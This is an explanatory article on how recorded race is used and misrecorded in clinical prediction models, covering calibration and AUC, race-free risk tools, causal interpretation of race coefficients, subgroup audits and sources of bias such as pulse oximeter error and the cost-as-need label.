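# Race in Clinical AI: Predicting Outcomes and Studying Racial Differences

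## Clinical prediction models and what recorded race means

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a patient has a condition or will have an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years or death within one year. Doctors and hospitals use these models to help decide who gets a test, a drug or a referral. Some models use the patient's race as an input and others leave it out. Researchers also build models specifically to compare racial groups.

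Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, distinguished two purposes a model can have. It may answer "a non–race related question", such as estimating the one-year risk of death for all patients, though it may still perform better for some racial groups than for others. It may also evaluate "a question or difference based on race", as when researchers examine how cancer risk factors and outcomes differ by race. The article argues that the role of race "must be deliberately addressed" in both cases.

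The mortality model addresses a non-race question, one that doctors ask about every patient regardless of race. The cancer study addresses a question about race, which is answered by comparing racial groups or explaining such a comparison. In the framework that Were and colleagues propose, the choice between these two kinds of question comes first, before anyone selects a population, gathers data, or develops, validates and deploys the model. Their perspective article reports no experiment, and they say the framework still has to prove useful on real cases.

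### How a prediction model works

Take the mortality model. Its developers start from the records of past patients, say everyone who entered a hospital in a given year. From each record they draw the inputs, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, and the label, which is the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. Here the label is whether the patient died within a year. Training is the search for a rule that leads from the inputs to the label. In logistic regression, an old and very common method, the rule multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

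risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights. Training sets the weights so that the predicted risks fit the past patients' outcomes as closely as possible. Newer machine-learning methods use more flexible rules than a weighted sum, but they also learn from inputs and labels.

Suppose x₂ is recorded race, coded 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The model is then race-aware, whereas a race-unaware model omits this term. The weight b₂ shifts the predicted risk of every Black patient in the same direction, however much those patients differ in income, neighbourhood or ancestry.

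Developers test the model on records kept out of its training. A model that does well on this test may not do as well at another hospital, where the patients, measuring devices and routines of care can differ. Were and colleagues therefore suggest a silent trial at each new site, in which the model runs on real patients but staff do not see its results. Once in use, the model predicts each new patient's risk, and a decision threshold sets the level of risk at which the hospital acts. For example, a hospital might offer a palliative-care consultation to everyone whose predicted risk of death exceeds 50%. People have to choose the threshold by weighing the harm of missing a patient against the harm of acting needlessly, because the training data cannot supply it.

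Ten invented patients are enough to show the usual measures of performance.

| Patient | Predicted risk of death within a year | Outcome | Above the 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | survived | no |
| B | 10% | survived | no |
| C | 15% | survived | no |
| D | 30% | died | no |
| E | 40% | survived | no |
| F | 45% | survived | no |
| G | 55% | died | yes |
| H | 60% | survived | yes |
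| I | 65% | died | yes |
| J | 75% | died | yes |

Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches the rate at which the outcome occurs. Patients A to E have an average predicted risk of 20%, and one of the five died. Patients F to J average 60%, and three of the five died. The model is well calibrated on this coarse check, though a real check would need hundreds or thousands of patients.

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a model gives a higher predicted risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. If four patients died and six survived, there are 24 ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. If the patient who died had the higher predicted risk in 20 of those pairs, the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. The AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for random ranking.

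Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. At the 50% threshold, the model flags three of the four patients who died (75% sensitivity) and leaves five of the six survivors unflagged (83% specificity). Lowering the threshold to 25% would flag all four patients who died, but specificity would drop to 50%.

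A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the model gave every patient half the risk in the table, the ranking would be the same and the AUC would stay at 0.83, but the calibration would be badly off and the 50% threshold would flag nobody. A model can fail in this way for one racial group while its overall figures look fine, so developers run a subgroup audit, which checks performance separately in each racial group. The audit depends on the race field in each patient's record.

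### A social category that stands in for other things

Recorded race is the social category entered in a patient's record, either reported by the patient or judged by someone else. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets the racial categories for US federal data, calls these categories "socio-political constructs" in *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically.

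Genetic ancestry, meaning the populations from which a person's DNA descends, differs from race, and racial categories track it poorly. The All of Us Research Program of the US National Institutes of Health compared the two in more than 230,000 unrelated participants, using about two million common genetic variants. *Research supports moving away from race as a risk factor* (2025), a physician's summary, reports that the program found gradients of genetic variation within the self-identified groups. Ancestry still matters to medicine. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, acknowledges that some diseases are more common among people of certain ancestries. But a doctor who infers a patient's ancestry from their recorded race will often be wrong.

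Race in a model is therefore usually a proxy, a variable that stands in for something unmeasured but correlated with it. It can stand in at once for income, exposure to racism, access to care and, imperfectly, ancestry. The weight b₂ in a race-aware model combines all of these and does not show how much each contributes. Were and colleagues cite a study of a model that predicted deaths in hospital. Its predictions for Black patients improved once the researchers added location, income, wealth, language and education to the inputs. The medical data had evidently lacked some information about social conditions, although better prediction does not establish that those conditions caused the deaths. Were and colleagues ask developers to consider whether such data could supplement or replace race, and warn against using race as a stand-in for genetic variation.

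Other inputs can also be proxies for race. Were and colleagues point out that a race-unaware model may produce unfair results because its remaining variables correlate with race.

### Categories that move

The meaning of a racial category depends on where and when it was recorded. *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how the categories changed in the United States. In 1977 the federal government set four racial categories (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and two separate ethnic categories (Hispanic and not Hispanic). People of mixed descent went into whichever category best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 revision split Asians from Pacific Islanders and made self-identification the preferred method. The 2024 revision merged race and ethnicity into a single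 question and added "Middle Eastern or North African", which brought the minimum set to seven categories.

Until then, federal statistics had automatically counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). A patient of Lebanese descent may be listed as White in an old record and Middle Eastern in a new one. Developers who train a model on the old records cannot audit it for a group that those records do not identify.

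The new categories are spreading slowly and may not last. The US military put them on its entry form in June 2024. But OMB has twice postponed the deadline for federal agencies to submit their plans, most recently to March 2027, and the Census Bureau has decided to keep the 1997 categories in its 2027 American Community Survey, according to TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). In December 2025 the government's chief statistician disclosed that the Trump administration had begun a new review of the standards.

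Hospitals also differ in how they record race and ethnicity. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) describes a project that is pooling the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients for AI research. All its sites used the two standard ethnicity options, but some had over 100 subcategories. Some sites offered multiracial patients a "multiracial" box, and others had them tick every category that applied.

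### Errors and gaps in the record

Even when the categories are settled, a patient's recorded race may be wrong. Researchers usually test this by treating the patient's own answer as the truth and calculating the record's sensitivity, the share of people identifying with a group whom the record also places in that group. In *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, McAdam, Richard and colleagues (2025) did this for 6,009 US service members, retirees and dependants who had filled in a questionnaire for a COVID-19 study. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, an older study from the Department of Veterans Affairs, compared race as observed by others with veterans' own reports. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* covers mothers who gave birth in Florida. The table gives the sensitivity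 in each setting, with the military column limited to service members and retirees.

| Group | Military | Veterans | Florida mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93% | 98% | 91% |
| Black | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Hispanic | 80% | 86% | 81% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 84% | 35% | 57% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 62% | 32% | 28% |

White and Black patients have the best figures in all three columns, and American Indians and Alaska Natives have the worst. However, *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study of electronic records in which sensitivity for Black patients was only 70.9%, though specificity was 98.8%. Those records rarely labelled other patients as Black, but they missed nearly three in ten Black patients.

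The military figures also make the records look somewhat more accurate than they are, because McAdam and colleagues left people who chose more than one race out of these calculations. The military database records only one race per person. Of the service members and retirees who described themselves as both White and Black, it listed 41% as Black, 32% as "Other" and 15% as White.

Race is also often missing from records. About 63% of the dependants in the military study had no race on record because their enrolment form has no question about it. Tsalidis and colleagues cite a New York City health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% of whom had no race or ethnicity in their electronic records. Among patients there who entered their own race or ethnicity, 66.5% chose something different from what was already in their record. Part of the explanation is that clerks have often judged race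 by surname or appearance, and many staff find the question awkward to ask.

A rough calculation shows how such errors can shrink a difference between groups. Suppose 20% of 1,000 American Indian patients and 10% of 9,000 other patients die within a year. If their records are as accurate as the military's, 62% of the American Indian patients are listed as American Indian, and only 57% of the people listed that way describe themselves as American Indian. If the errors are unrelated to who dies, the death rate is 15.7% in the recorded American Indian group and 10.4% among everyone else, so a true gap of ten percentage points shrinks to about five. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) studied 4,333 participants and found that children's recorded race exactly matched their parents' report in 41% to 78% of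 cases, depending on the health system. They conclude that errors of this size cast doubt both on findings of disparity and on findings of no disparity.

The harm from a wrong race entry depends on the model's purpose. If the mortality model doesn't use race as an input, the error changes nobody's predicted risk, though it makes the audit of racial subgroups less accurate. In the cancer study, whose purpose is to compare racial groups, the error puts the patient in the wrong group.

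### Taking race out of the tools

For decades, some medical tools used race as an input. One calculator estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean and gave lower estimates for Black and Hispanic women. According to Were and colleagues, these lower estimates discouraged these women from attempting labour and made further caesareans more likely.

More and more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief published in November. The change is uneven. In 2025 the trade magazine For The Record described a study that identified 48 clinical calculators that use race, only seven of which had a revised version without it, including one that estimates the risk of heart disease. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*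 (2026), an opinion piece by a physician, says that the PREVENT equations, which estimate cardiovascular risk without race, became the norm in March 2026. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that even the race-free equation for kidney function, the best-known case, has been adopted unevenly. In California, the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit, found a "long tail" of lesser-known race-based tools in records software, laboratory reference ranges and departmental protocols. The summary by the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) adds that nobody keeps a consistent inventory of them.

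Supporters of removal argue that these tools treat a social category as biological, and that patients have lost care as a result. The evidence on ancestry and record-keeping largely supports them, but it does not show that a model always does better without race. Were and colleagues, who are sympathetic to removal, warn that simply discarding race can do greater harm, because race may correlate with differences in outcome that no other input captures. Tsalidis and colleagues mention a model of glaucoma progression that was tested on patients from outside its training data. It came closer to equalized odds (equal sensitivity and equal specificity across groups) when it included race and ethnicity.

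The US government has begun to remove race from some of its data. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid has stopped collecting the race of patients diagnosed with kidney failure, according to TPM's *The Trump Admin's War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements*. In September 2026 the administration proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The census has covered the topic since 1790, but the administration said that personal questions might distort the count.

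The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) uses heart disease to show what would be lost without these data. Heart disease killed around 85,000 Black and 520,000 White Americans in 2023, but the age-adjusted death rate is 21% higher among Black Americans. A fair comparison requires the census total for each group as a denominator and an adjustment for the higher average age of White Americans. A doctor can calculate a patient's heart risk with an equation that doesn't use race, but if race weren't recorded, nobody could measure the 21% gap or find out whether the equation underestimates the risk of Black patients.

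## Two questions a model can ask, and the roles race can play in each

A patient's predicted heart risk and the 21% gap in heart deaths are different quantities, even when researchers calculate both from the same records. To state the difference exactly, let Y be the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), X the model's inputs other than race, and G the racial group entered in the patient's record.

### The quantity behind each purpose

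For a non-race question, the quantity is

P(Y = 1 | X = x)

or, in words, the probability of the outcome among patients whose inputs have the values x. A race-aware model estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g) instead. Developers want either number for the same reason, to inform a decision about a patient, and they judge it by that use. Do the predicted risks match what happens to new patients? Do doctors who see the predictions make better decisions than doctors who don't? A model can pass both tests while nobody knows why patients with those inputs have the risk they have.

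A question about race seeks a comparison. The simplest is the gap in risk between two groups:

P(Y = 1 | G = B) − P(Y = 1 | G = A)

Researchers may also want to know whether a risk factor relates to the outcome differently in the two groups. If H is hypertension (high blood pressure), the quantity is

[P(Y = 1 | H = 1, G = B) − P(Y = 1 | H = 0, G = B)] − [P(Y = 1 | H = 1, G = A) − P(Y = 1 | H = 0, G = A)]

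Each bracket is the extra risk associated with hypertension in one group. Researchers may instead want to know how much of the gap a given change would remove, such as making hypertension no more common in group B than in group A. Nobody has observed the result of that change, so estimating it requires assumptions about causes as well as data.

Here are invented figures for 1,000 people in each group, followed for ten years.

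| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People without hypertension | 800 | 600 |
| Strokes among them | 80 (10%) | 60 (10%) |
| People with hypertension | 200 | 400 |
| Strokes among them | 60 (30%) | 120 (30%) |
| All strokes | 140 (14%) | 180 (18%) |

A model that uses only hypertension predicts a 10% risk of stroke for people without it and 30% for people with it. Those risks are correct in both racial groups, A and B, so the model is calibrated in both, and adding race would not change anyone's prediction. Yet 14% of group A and 18% of group B have a stroke, because hypertension is twice as common in group B.

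The same data can answer different questions. To estimate one patient's risk, a doctor needs to know only whether that patient has hypertension. A health department measuring the gap in stroke rates between the groups would find a difference of four percentage points. It would also find that hypertension is associated with the same increase in risk, 20 percentage points, in both groups. If hypertension causes those extra strokes, cutting its prevalence in group B to 20% would lower the group's stroke rate to 14% and close the gap.

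Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call this pattern covariate shift. The groups differ in their inputs, but the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in every group. They show that under covariate shift, the best possible model without race is also the best possible model for every group.

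Now suppose that everyone in group B faces five more percentage points of risk, with or without hypertension, perhaps because care is harder to get. Their risks are now 15% without hypertension and 35% with it, and 23% of the group have a stroke. A model without race would predict about 12% and 33% for everyone, too high for group A and too low for group B, so adding race would now improve its predictions. The gap between the groups is nine points, and equal rates of hypertension would remove only four of them. Hypertension still adds 20 points of risk in both groups, but it triples the risk in group A and multiplies it by 2.3 in group B. Whether its relation to stroke "differs by race" therefore depends on whether researchers subtract the risks or divide them, and they should say which they did.

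### Five roles for one field

The race field can have several roles. It is an input when the model uses it to calculate a patient's risk. It is an audit variable when developers sort finished predictions by race to check them. It is the basis for separate models when developers split the records by race and train one model on each part. It is the object of comparison when the difference between groups is what researchers want to study.

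Race can also be a proxy, meaning that it stands in for something else. The other four roles describe how an analyst uses the race field, so race may be a proxy in any of them, and the analyst may not know it. Were and colleagues therefore advise developers to examine what race represents in a model and use what they find to form new hypotheses.

Purpose and input are independent of each other, as these examples show.

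| | Race is an input | Race is not an input |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-race question** | A mortality model that uses recorded race along with age and blood results | A mortality model that uses only age and blood results |
| **Question about race** | A regression of stroke on race and hypertension, to see what gap remains among people with the same hypertension status | A stroke model trained without race, whose predictions researchers then compare between Black and White patients |

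Leaving out the race field may also change a model's predictions less than expected. Pfohl and colleagues consider a case where the other inputs differ so much between groups that they almost identify a patient's race. The best model without the race field then makes nearly the same predictions as the best model with it.

The inclusion of race as a variable doesn't by itself show what a study is for. In *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021) reviewed 15 North American air pollution studies, chosen as examples. Six used race as an input to answer a question about pollution. They adjusted for it as a confounder, meaning something associated with both pollution and health that could make the link between them misleading. Four tested whether pollution harmed some racial groups more than others, and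 five made race the main variable of interest, mostly to compare how much pollution each group breathed. The studies rarely gave a formal interpretation of the "effect" of race, so the reviewers had to infer its role from the text.

A larger review shows which questions about race researchers tend to pursue. Dey, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, found 178 studies covering California, after setting aside the very many that used race only as a confounder. Of these, 107 tested whether the link between pollution and health differed by race and 65 measured differences in exposure. Only nine estimated how much of a racial gap in health passes through pollution, which is the quantity closest to what a policy of cleaner air might change. (A few studies did more than one of these.)

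### Prediction and causal explanation

Epidemiologists have a related and better-known way of sorting questions. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and causal inference. Description summarises a feature of the world, such as the share of patients with diabetes. Prediction maps inputs to outputs, such as test results on admission to death within a week. Causal inference estimates what would happen if the world were different, for instance if everyone were screened for colon cancer. Hernán and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are "not always sharp".

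Their division cuts across the one between race and non-race questions. Each of the six combinations is a question somebody might reasonably want answered.

| | Description | Prediction | Causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-race question** | How many people had a stroke last year? | How likely is this patient to have a stroke within ten years? | Would a statin lower this patient's risk? |
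| **Question about race** | How much higher is the stroke rate in group B? | How large will the gap be in ten years? | How much of the gap would close if hypertension were equally common in both groups? |

A clinical prediction model answers only the middle question in the upper row, and its prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. Hernán and colleagues point out that a previous hospital stay helps predict which patients with heart failure will die, but nobody would try to save lives by no longer hospitalizing patients. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats decision as a further task with its own target and test of success, and holds that success at one task does not establish success at another.

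Hernán and colleagues distinguish causal inference from prediction by the knowledge it requires. Experts have to choose the inputs and outcome for a prediction model, but an algorithm can do the rest, and anyone can measure how well the model predicts outcomes in new patients. A causal analysis also requires knowledge of what causes what, much of which cannot be verified from the data. Their students at Harvard Medical School compete to build the best predictive model, but they cannot hold a similar contest for causal estimates because there is often no objective way to tell from the data which estimate is closest to the truth.

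They illustrate the danger with smoking in pregnancy. Birthweight is an excellent predictor of whether a baby will survive, so a predictive algorithm will use it. But a researcher who adjusts for birthweight when estimating the harm of smoking gets the absurd result that smoking seems to protect low-birthweight babies, because those whose mothers smoked die less often. This happens because smoking itself lowers birthweight, while a small baby whose mother didn't smoke is small for some other reason, which may well be more dangerous.

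*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) presents 31 items that a 14-member expert panel agreed on over five rounds of meetings. Item 2 is a warning against confusing the goals of prediction, which depend only on correlations, with those of causal inference. Including race in a model may improve its predictions without supporting any specific conclusion about why it does.

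The panel holds that race can affect health only indirectly, through racism. Race can be a useful predictor either because of this effect or because it is a proxy for unmeasured causes. For a prediction to be valid, the correlation only has to hold in other groups of patients selected in a similar way. To explain a racial difference, researchers have to establish which of these causes produced it.

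### Why a coefficient is not an effect

People usually move from prediction to unjustified explanation by misreading a table of regression coefficients, the weights that a model gives its inputs. In a typical medical paper, the first table describes the patients, and the second lists a coefficient for every variable in the model, each adjusted for all the others. Readers tend to take each coefficient as the effect of its variable. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) explained why this is wrong even when the model is correct.

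Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. The model includes HIV, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, HIV and stroke, that smoking affects HIV and stroke, and that HIV affects stroke. The HIV coefficient then measures the total effect of HIV. The smoking coefficient doesn't measure the total effect of smoking, because the model compares people with the same HIV status and so leaves out any stroke risk that smoking adds by making infection more likely. The age coefficient leaves out any effect that age has through smoking and HIV.

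If an unmeasured factor such as chronic stress affects both smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still sound, because adjusting for smoking removes the confounding. But the smoking coefficient now includes some of the harm caused by stress. The adjustment for smoking, which the HIV estimate needs, also biases the age coefficient. Age and stress both affect smoking, so among people who smoke the same amount, age and stress become correlated although they were unrelated before.

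*Reflection on modern methods*, a tutorial on regression models, concludes that a researcher who wants to estimate the effect of a different exposure generally needs a different model. Westreich and Greenland suggest printing only the main exposure's coefficient in the table and listing the adjustment variables in a footnote. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) describes a large literature in which studies still report "associated factors" without specifying whether the aim is to describe, predict or explain. A logistic regression can have the same formula for all three aims, so they are easy to confuse.

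The coefficient for race means little on its own because it depends on the model's other inputs. In the stroke example, a logistic regression with race as its only input gives group B a coefficient of about 0.30, which reproduces the difference between 14% and 18%. Adding hypertension as an input reduces the coefficient to exactly zero. Neither number is "the effect of race". Someone who saw only the zero might conclude that there was no racial gap in strokes, even though group B had 40 more strokes per 1,000 people.

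Developers of prediction models choose inputs for accuracy and convenience, so the coefficient for race reflects whatever those inputs leave out. It can change when a hospital adds a new blood test to the model. Ladin and colleagues warn that a variable's coefficient in a valid prediction model may even have the opposite sign from the variable's causal effect.

A coefficient for race can be informative when researchers choose the other variables to suit the comparison they want to make. VanderWeele and Robinson (2013), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, consider a regression that adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life. Under suitable conditions, the coefficient for race estimates how much of a disparity would remain if the groups' early circumstances were made the same and people's race were left unchanged.

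They also discuss a stronger reading that is much harder to defend, in which the coefficient is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. Benmarhnia and colleagues explain that causal estimates normally depend on comparable groups, a well-defined exposure, and enough people in every combination of circumstances. All three conditions are hard to meet for race. Nobody can assign it at random, its causes go back centuries, and it covers many different experiences. Segregation has also made some combinations of race and wealth so rare that a regression may be basing its estimates for them on almost no one.

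Some epidemiologists conclude that race has no definable causal effect, because no experiment could change it. Others reply that a cause need not be something an experimenter can manipulate. Studies that vary only what a decision-maker sees offer some middle ground, for example by giving clinicians fictitious patients who are identical except for race. These studies can measure discrimination in diagnosis, though Benmarhnia and colleagues note that scholars still disagree about what "discrimination" means there. For most clinical records, the weaker reading is safer because it refers to a change that somebody could in principle make.

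### Three difficult cases

**Separate models for accuracy.** Suppose a hospital trains one mortality model on Black patients and another on White patients because this gives more accurate predictions. Race determines which model a patient gets, but the question is still how likely that patient is to die. Mathematically, separate models are another way to write P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g), but they can have practical advantages. Pfohl and colleagues used census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000, and found a calibration problem for the group listed as "Other". Separate models corrected the problem, while adding race as an input did not.

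Comparing the two models to draw conclusions about race is a different purpose, one they were not built for. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as a diagnosis of hypertension and a blood pressure reading, one model may rely on the diagnosis and the other on the reading for no medical reason. Agreement between the models can also mislead. Separate models for the stroke data would be identical, with 10% and 30% in each, despite the four-point gap.

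Researchers who want to compare risk factors can fit a single model with extra terms that let each factor's coefficient vary by race. How they code race then affects what the main coefficients mean. If White patients are coded as zero, the main coefficient for hypertension applies only to White patients, though a reader may think it applies to everyone. In *Regression with race-modifiers*, Kowal (2024) proposes different constraints that keep the main coefficients almost the same when the race terms are added. Kowal applied the method to the reading scores of 27,638 schoolchildren in North Carolina and found that the links between scores and air pollution, racial isolation and mother's age varied by race.

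Researchers sometimes train a model without race and then compare how it arrived at its predictions for each racial group. They often use SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs. This comparison is about race even though the model never receives the race field, but it may not answer the question the researchers have in mind.

In the stroke data, the average predicted risk is 16%. If hypertension is the model's only input, its SHAP value is +14 points for everyone who has it and −6 for everyone who doesn't. Its average SHAP value is −2 points in group A and +2 in group B. These averages differ only because hypertension is more common in group B, so they don't show that it matters more there.

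The researchers could also make the reverse error and miss a real difference. Suppose hypertension really is more dangerous in group B, where 33% of those who have it suffer a stroke, against 24% in group A. There would still be 180 strokes among the 600 people with hypertension, or 30%, so the race-unaware model would produce exactly the same predictions and SHAP values as before. With more inputs, a model might pick up part of the difference through proxies for race, but the researchers could not count on it. They would need to let the relation between hypertension and stroke vary by race in the model, or compare the groups' actual outcomes.

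A subgroup audit is the hardest case because it compares racial groups, but usually aims to improve a model for individual patients. Suppose a clinic treats everyone whose predicted stroke risk is above 20%. The hypertension model then flags 60 of the 140 people in group A who go on to have a stroke, and 120 of the 180 in group B. Sensitivity is 43% in group A and 67% in group B. Specificity is higher in group A, at 84% compared with 66%.

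The model's predictions are correct for both groups, even though it appears to fail group A. Ladin and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of two million patients, in which they tested the formula that had generated the outcomes. Calibration was perfect and the AUC was nearly equal, but at a 10% threshold, sensitivity was 0.42 in the lower-risk group and 0.78 in the higher-risk group. Their panel therefore recommends comparing groups by calibration and AUC. Differences between groups can also affect the AUC, though. In the stroke data, it is 0.63 for group A and 0.66 for group B, again because the groups have different rates of hypertension.

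As an additional check, Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population so that its inputs match those of one group, then comparing the model's performance in that group with its performance in the reweighted population. If everyone had hypertension as rarely as group A does, overall sensitivity would also be 43%, so the check would show no unexplained difference. But a very poor race-unaware model could also pass this check, so they recommend using it alongside an ordinary audit.

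### Is auditing a third purpose?

An audit arguably addresses a third question. It compares predictions with outcomes within each group, so it measures a property of the model rather than a patient's risk or a gap in health between groups. A hospital could audit a model it had bought without knowing how the model worked or wanting to explain disparities.

Were and colleagues take the simpler view that validation is a later step in a model's life cycle, whatever the model's purpose. This seems better for most audits, because the standard for an audit depends on what the model is for. The mortality model, for example, needs to give accurate risks for every group, and an audit checks whether it does. Research on disparities needs similar checks, such as whether clinics detect hypertension equally well in both groups.

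Still, a routine audit compares a model's performance by race, so it needs a reliable race field and enough patients in each group. Some audits study a racial difference for its own sake, as when a regulator surveys a hundred hospitals to learn whether their models work less well for Black patients.

The more serious problem with having only two purposes is that the second covers too much. A health department needs accurate counts to establish that strokes are more common in group B. To find out whether hypertension is more dangerous in group B, it must follow people with and without hypertension in both groups. Before it promises that treating hypertension will close the gap, it needs evidence that treatment prevents strokes in the people it plans to treat.

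## Why a model that does not ask about race can work better for some groups

A mortality model that doesn't use race gives two patients with the same age, diagnoses and blood results the same predicted risk. Its predictions can still be much more accurate for White patients than for Black patients. Developers who want to correct this need to find the cause first, because recruiting more patients won't fix a faulty measuring device or a misleading label.

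### Too few patients from a group

Training a model means searching for the rule with the smallest average error across all records. Suppose 95% of the records come from group A and 5% from group B. If a change to the rule lowers the average error by 1 unit in group A but raises it by 10 units in group B, it still lowers the overall average error by 0.45 units (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10), so training will favour the change.

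Small samples also give unreliable estimates. If one in ten patients in a group dies, an estimate from 10,000 patients will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the true death rate, but an estimate from 100 can easily be off by 6 points. According to *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024), a model that avoids fitting such noise tends to predict close to the average for a small group, so it does worst on the group's unusual patients. The paper cites a study of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, where uneven representation of racial groups had a significant effect on performance and sensitivity fell as low as 25%.

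A shortage of records from a small group does the most harm when that group differs from the large one. If blood pressure has the same relation to stroke in both groups, the large group's records also help the model predict strokes in the small group.

This may be why group size often explains only part of the problem. In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) trained a race-unaware model on 418,968 US patients who had their prostate removed because of cancer. They measured its performance by the C-index, a version of the AUC for survival times, which is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies sooner. Within groups, the C-index was highest for the 328,937 White patients (0.690) and lowest for the 7,846 Asian patients (0.667). But it was lower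 for the 55,275 Black patients (0.681) than for the 18,648 Hispanic patients (0.685), even though the Hispanic group was a third of the size.

Do and colleagues also describe an earlier study of the same operation, in which researchers tried training on racially balanced data and training a separate model for each race. Neither approach helped the groups for which the original model had worked poorly.

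### Inputs measured less well

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on the finger, that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from light passing through the skin. Skin colour affects the reading. Staff can get a more reliable reading from a line placed in an artery, but they do this for far fewer patients.

*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of reading for 844 Black and 844 White patients in US intensive care units, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness.

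| Typical oxygen saturation | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial line | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Pulse oximeter | 99% | 98% |

The oximeter figure is 1.4 points higher than the arterial one for Black patients and 0.6 points higher for White patients. These differences compare summaries of whole groups, not readings taken at the same moment, so they are only a rough guide to the device's error.

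Suppose a model learns, mostly from White patients, the risk associated with an oximeter reading of 92%. A Black patient with the same reading probably has a lower true oxygen level, so the model's predicted risk will be too low. Adding Black patients to the training data would only partly help, because a race-unaware model would then learn a risk between those of the two groups. A more accurate oximeter would be a better remedy. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, a literature review, reports that the evidence on skin pigmentation has led regulators to reconsider these devices.

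An input can also be missing more often for some groups. The same review describes unequal ordering of laboratory tests such as lactate, a blood test used in sepsis. This inequality then affects the data used by models that predict sepsis. Cross and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns emergency beds partly by past diagnoses. If another hospital holds the record of a patient's heart failure, the model treats the patient as if they never had it. Poorer patients are more likely to receive care at several institutions, so the model will underestimate their risk more often.

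### A label that means different things in different groups

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems used to select patients with complex conditions for extra help. The model became the standard example of racial bias in a medical algorithm. The paper quotes an industry estimate that health systems applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

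The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the model was trained to predict the cost of care. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Suppose care for a White patient with four chronic conditions costs $10,000 a year, while care for an equally ill Black patient costs $8,000, the same as for a White patient with three conditions. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give both $8,000 patients the same score, although the Black patient is sicker.

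Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers retrained the model on measures of patients' health.

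This is label bias, which occurs when the mismatch between a label and what it is supposed to stand for differs between groups. Whether a label is biased depends on what the model is meant to predict. Cost would have been the right label for an insurer using the same model to forecast its spending.

Researchers have since started to build tests for label bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents one, AEquity, which helps developers choose between possible labels. The researchers returned to the problem of cost and need, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels. They report that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label.

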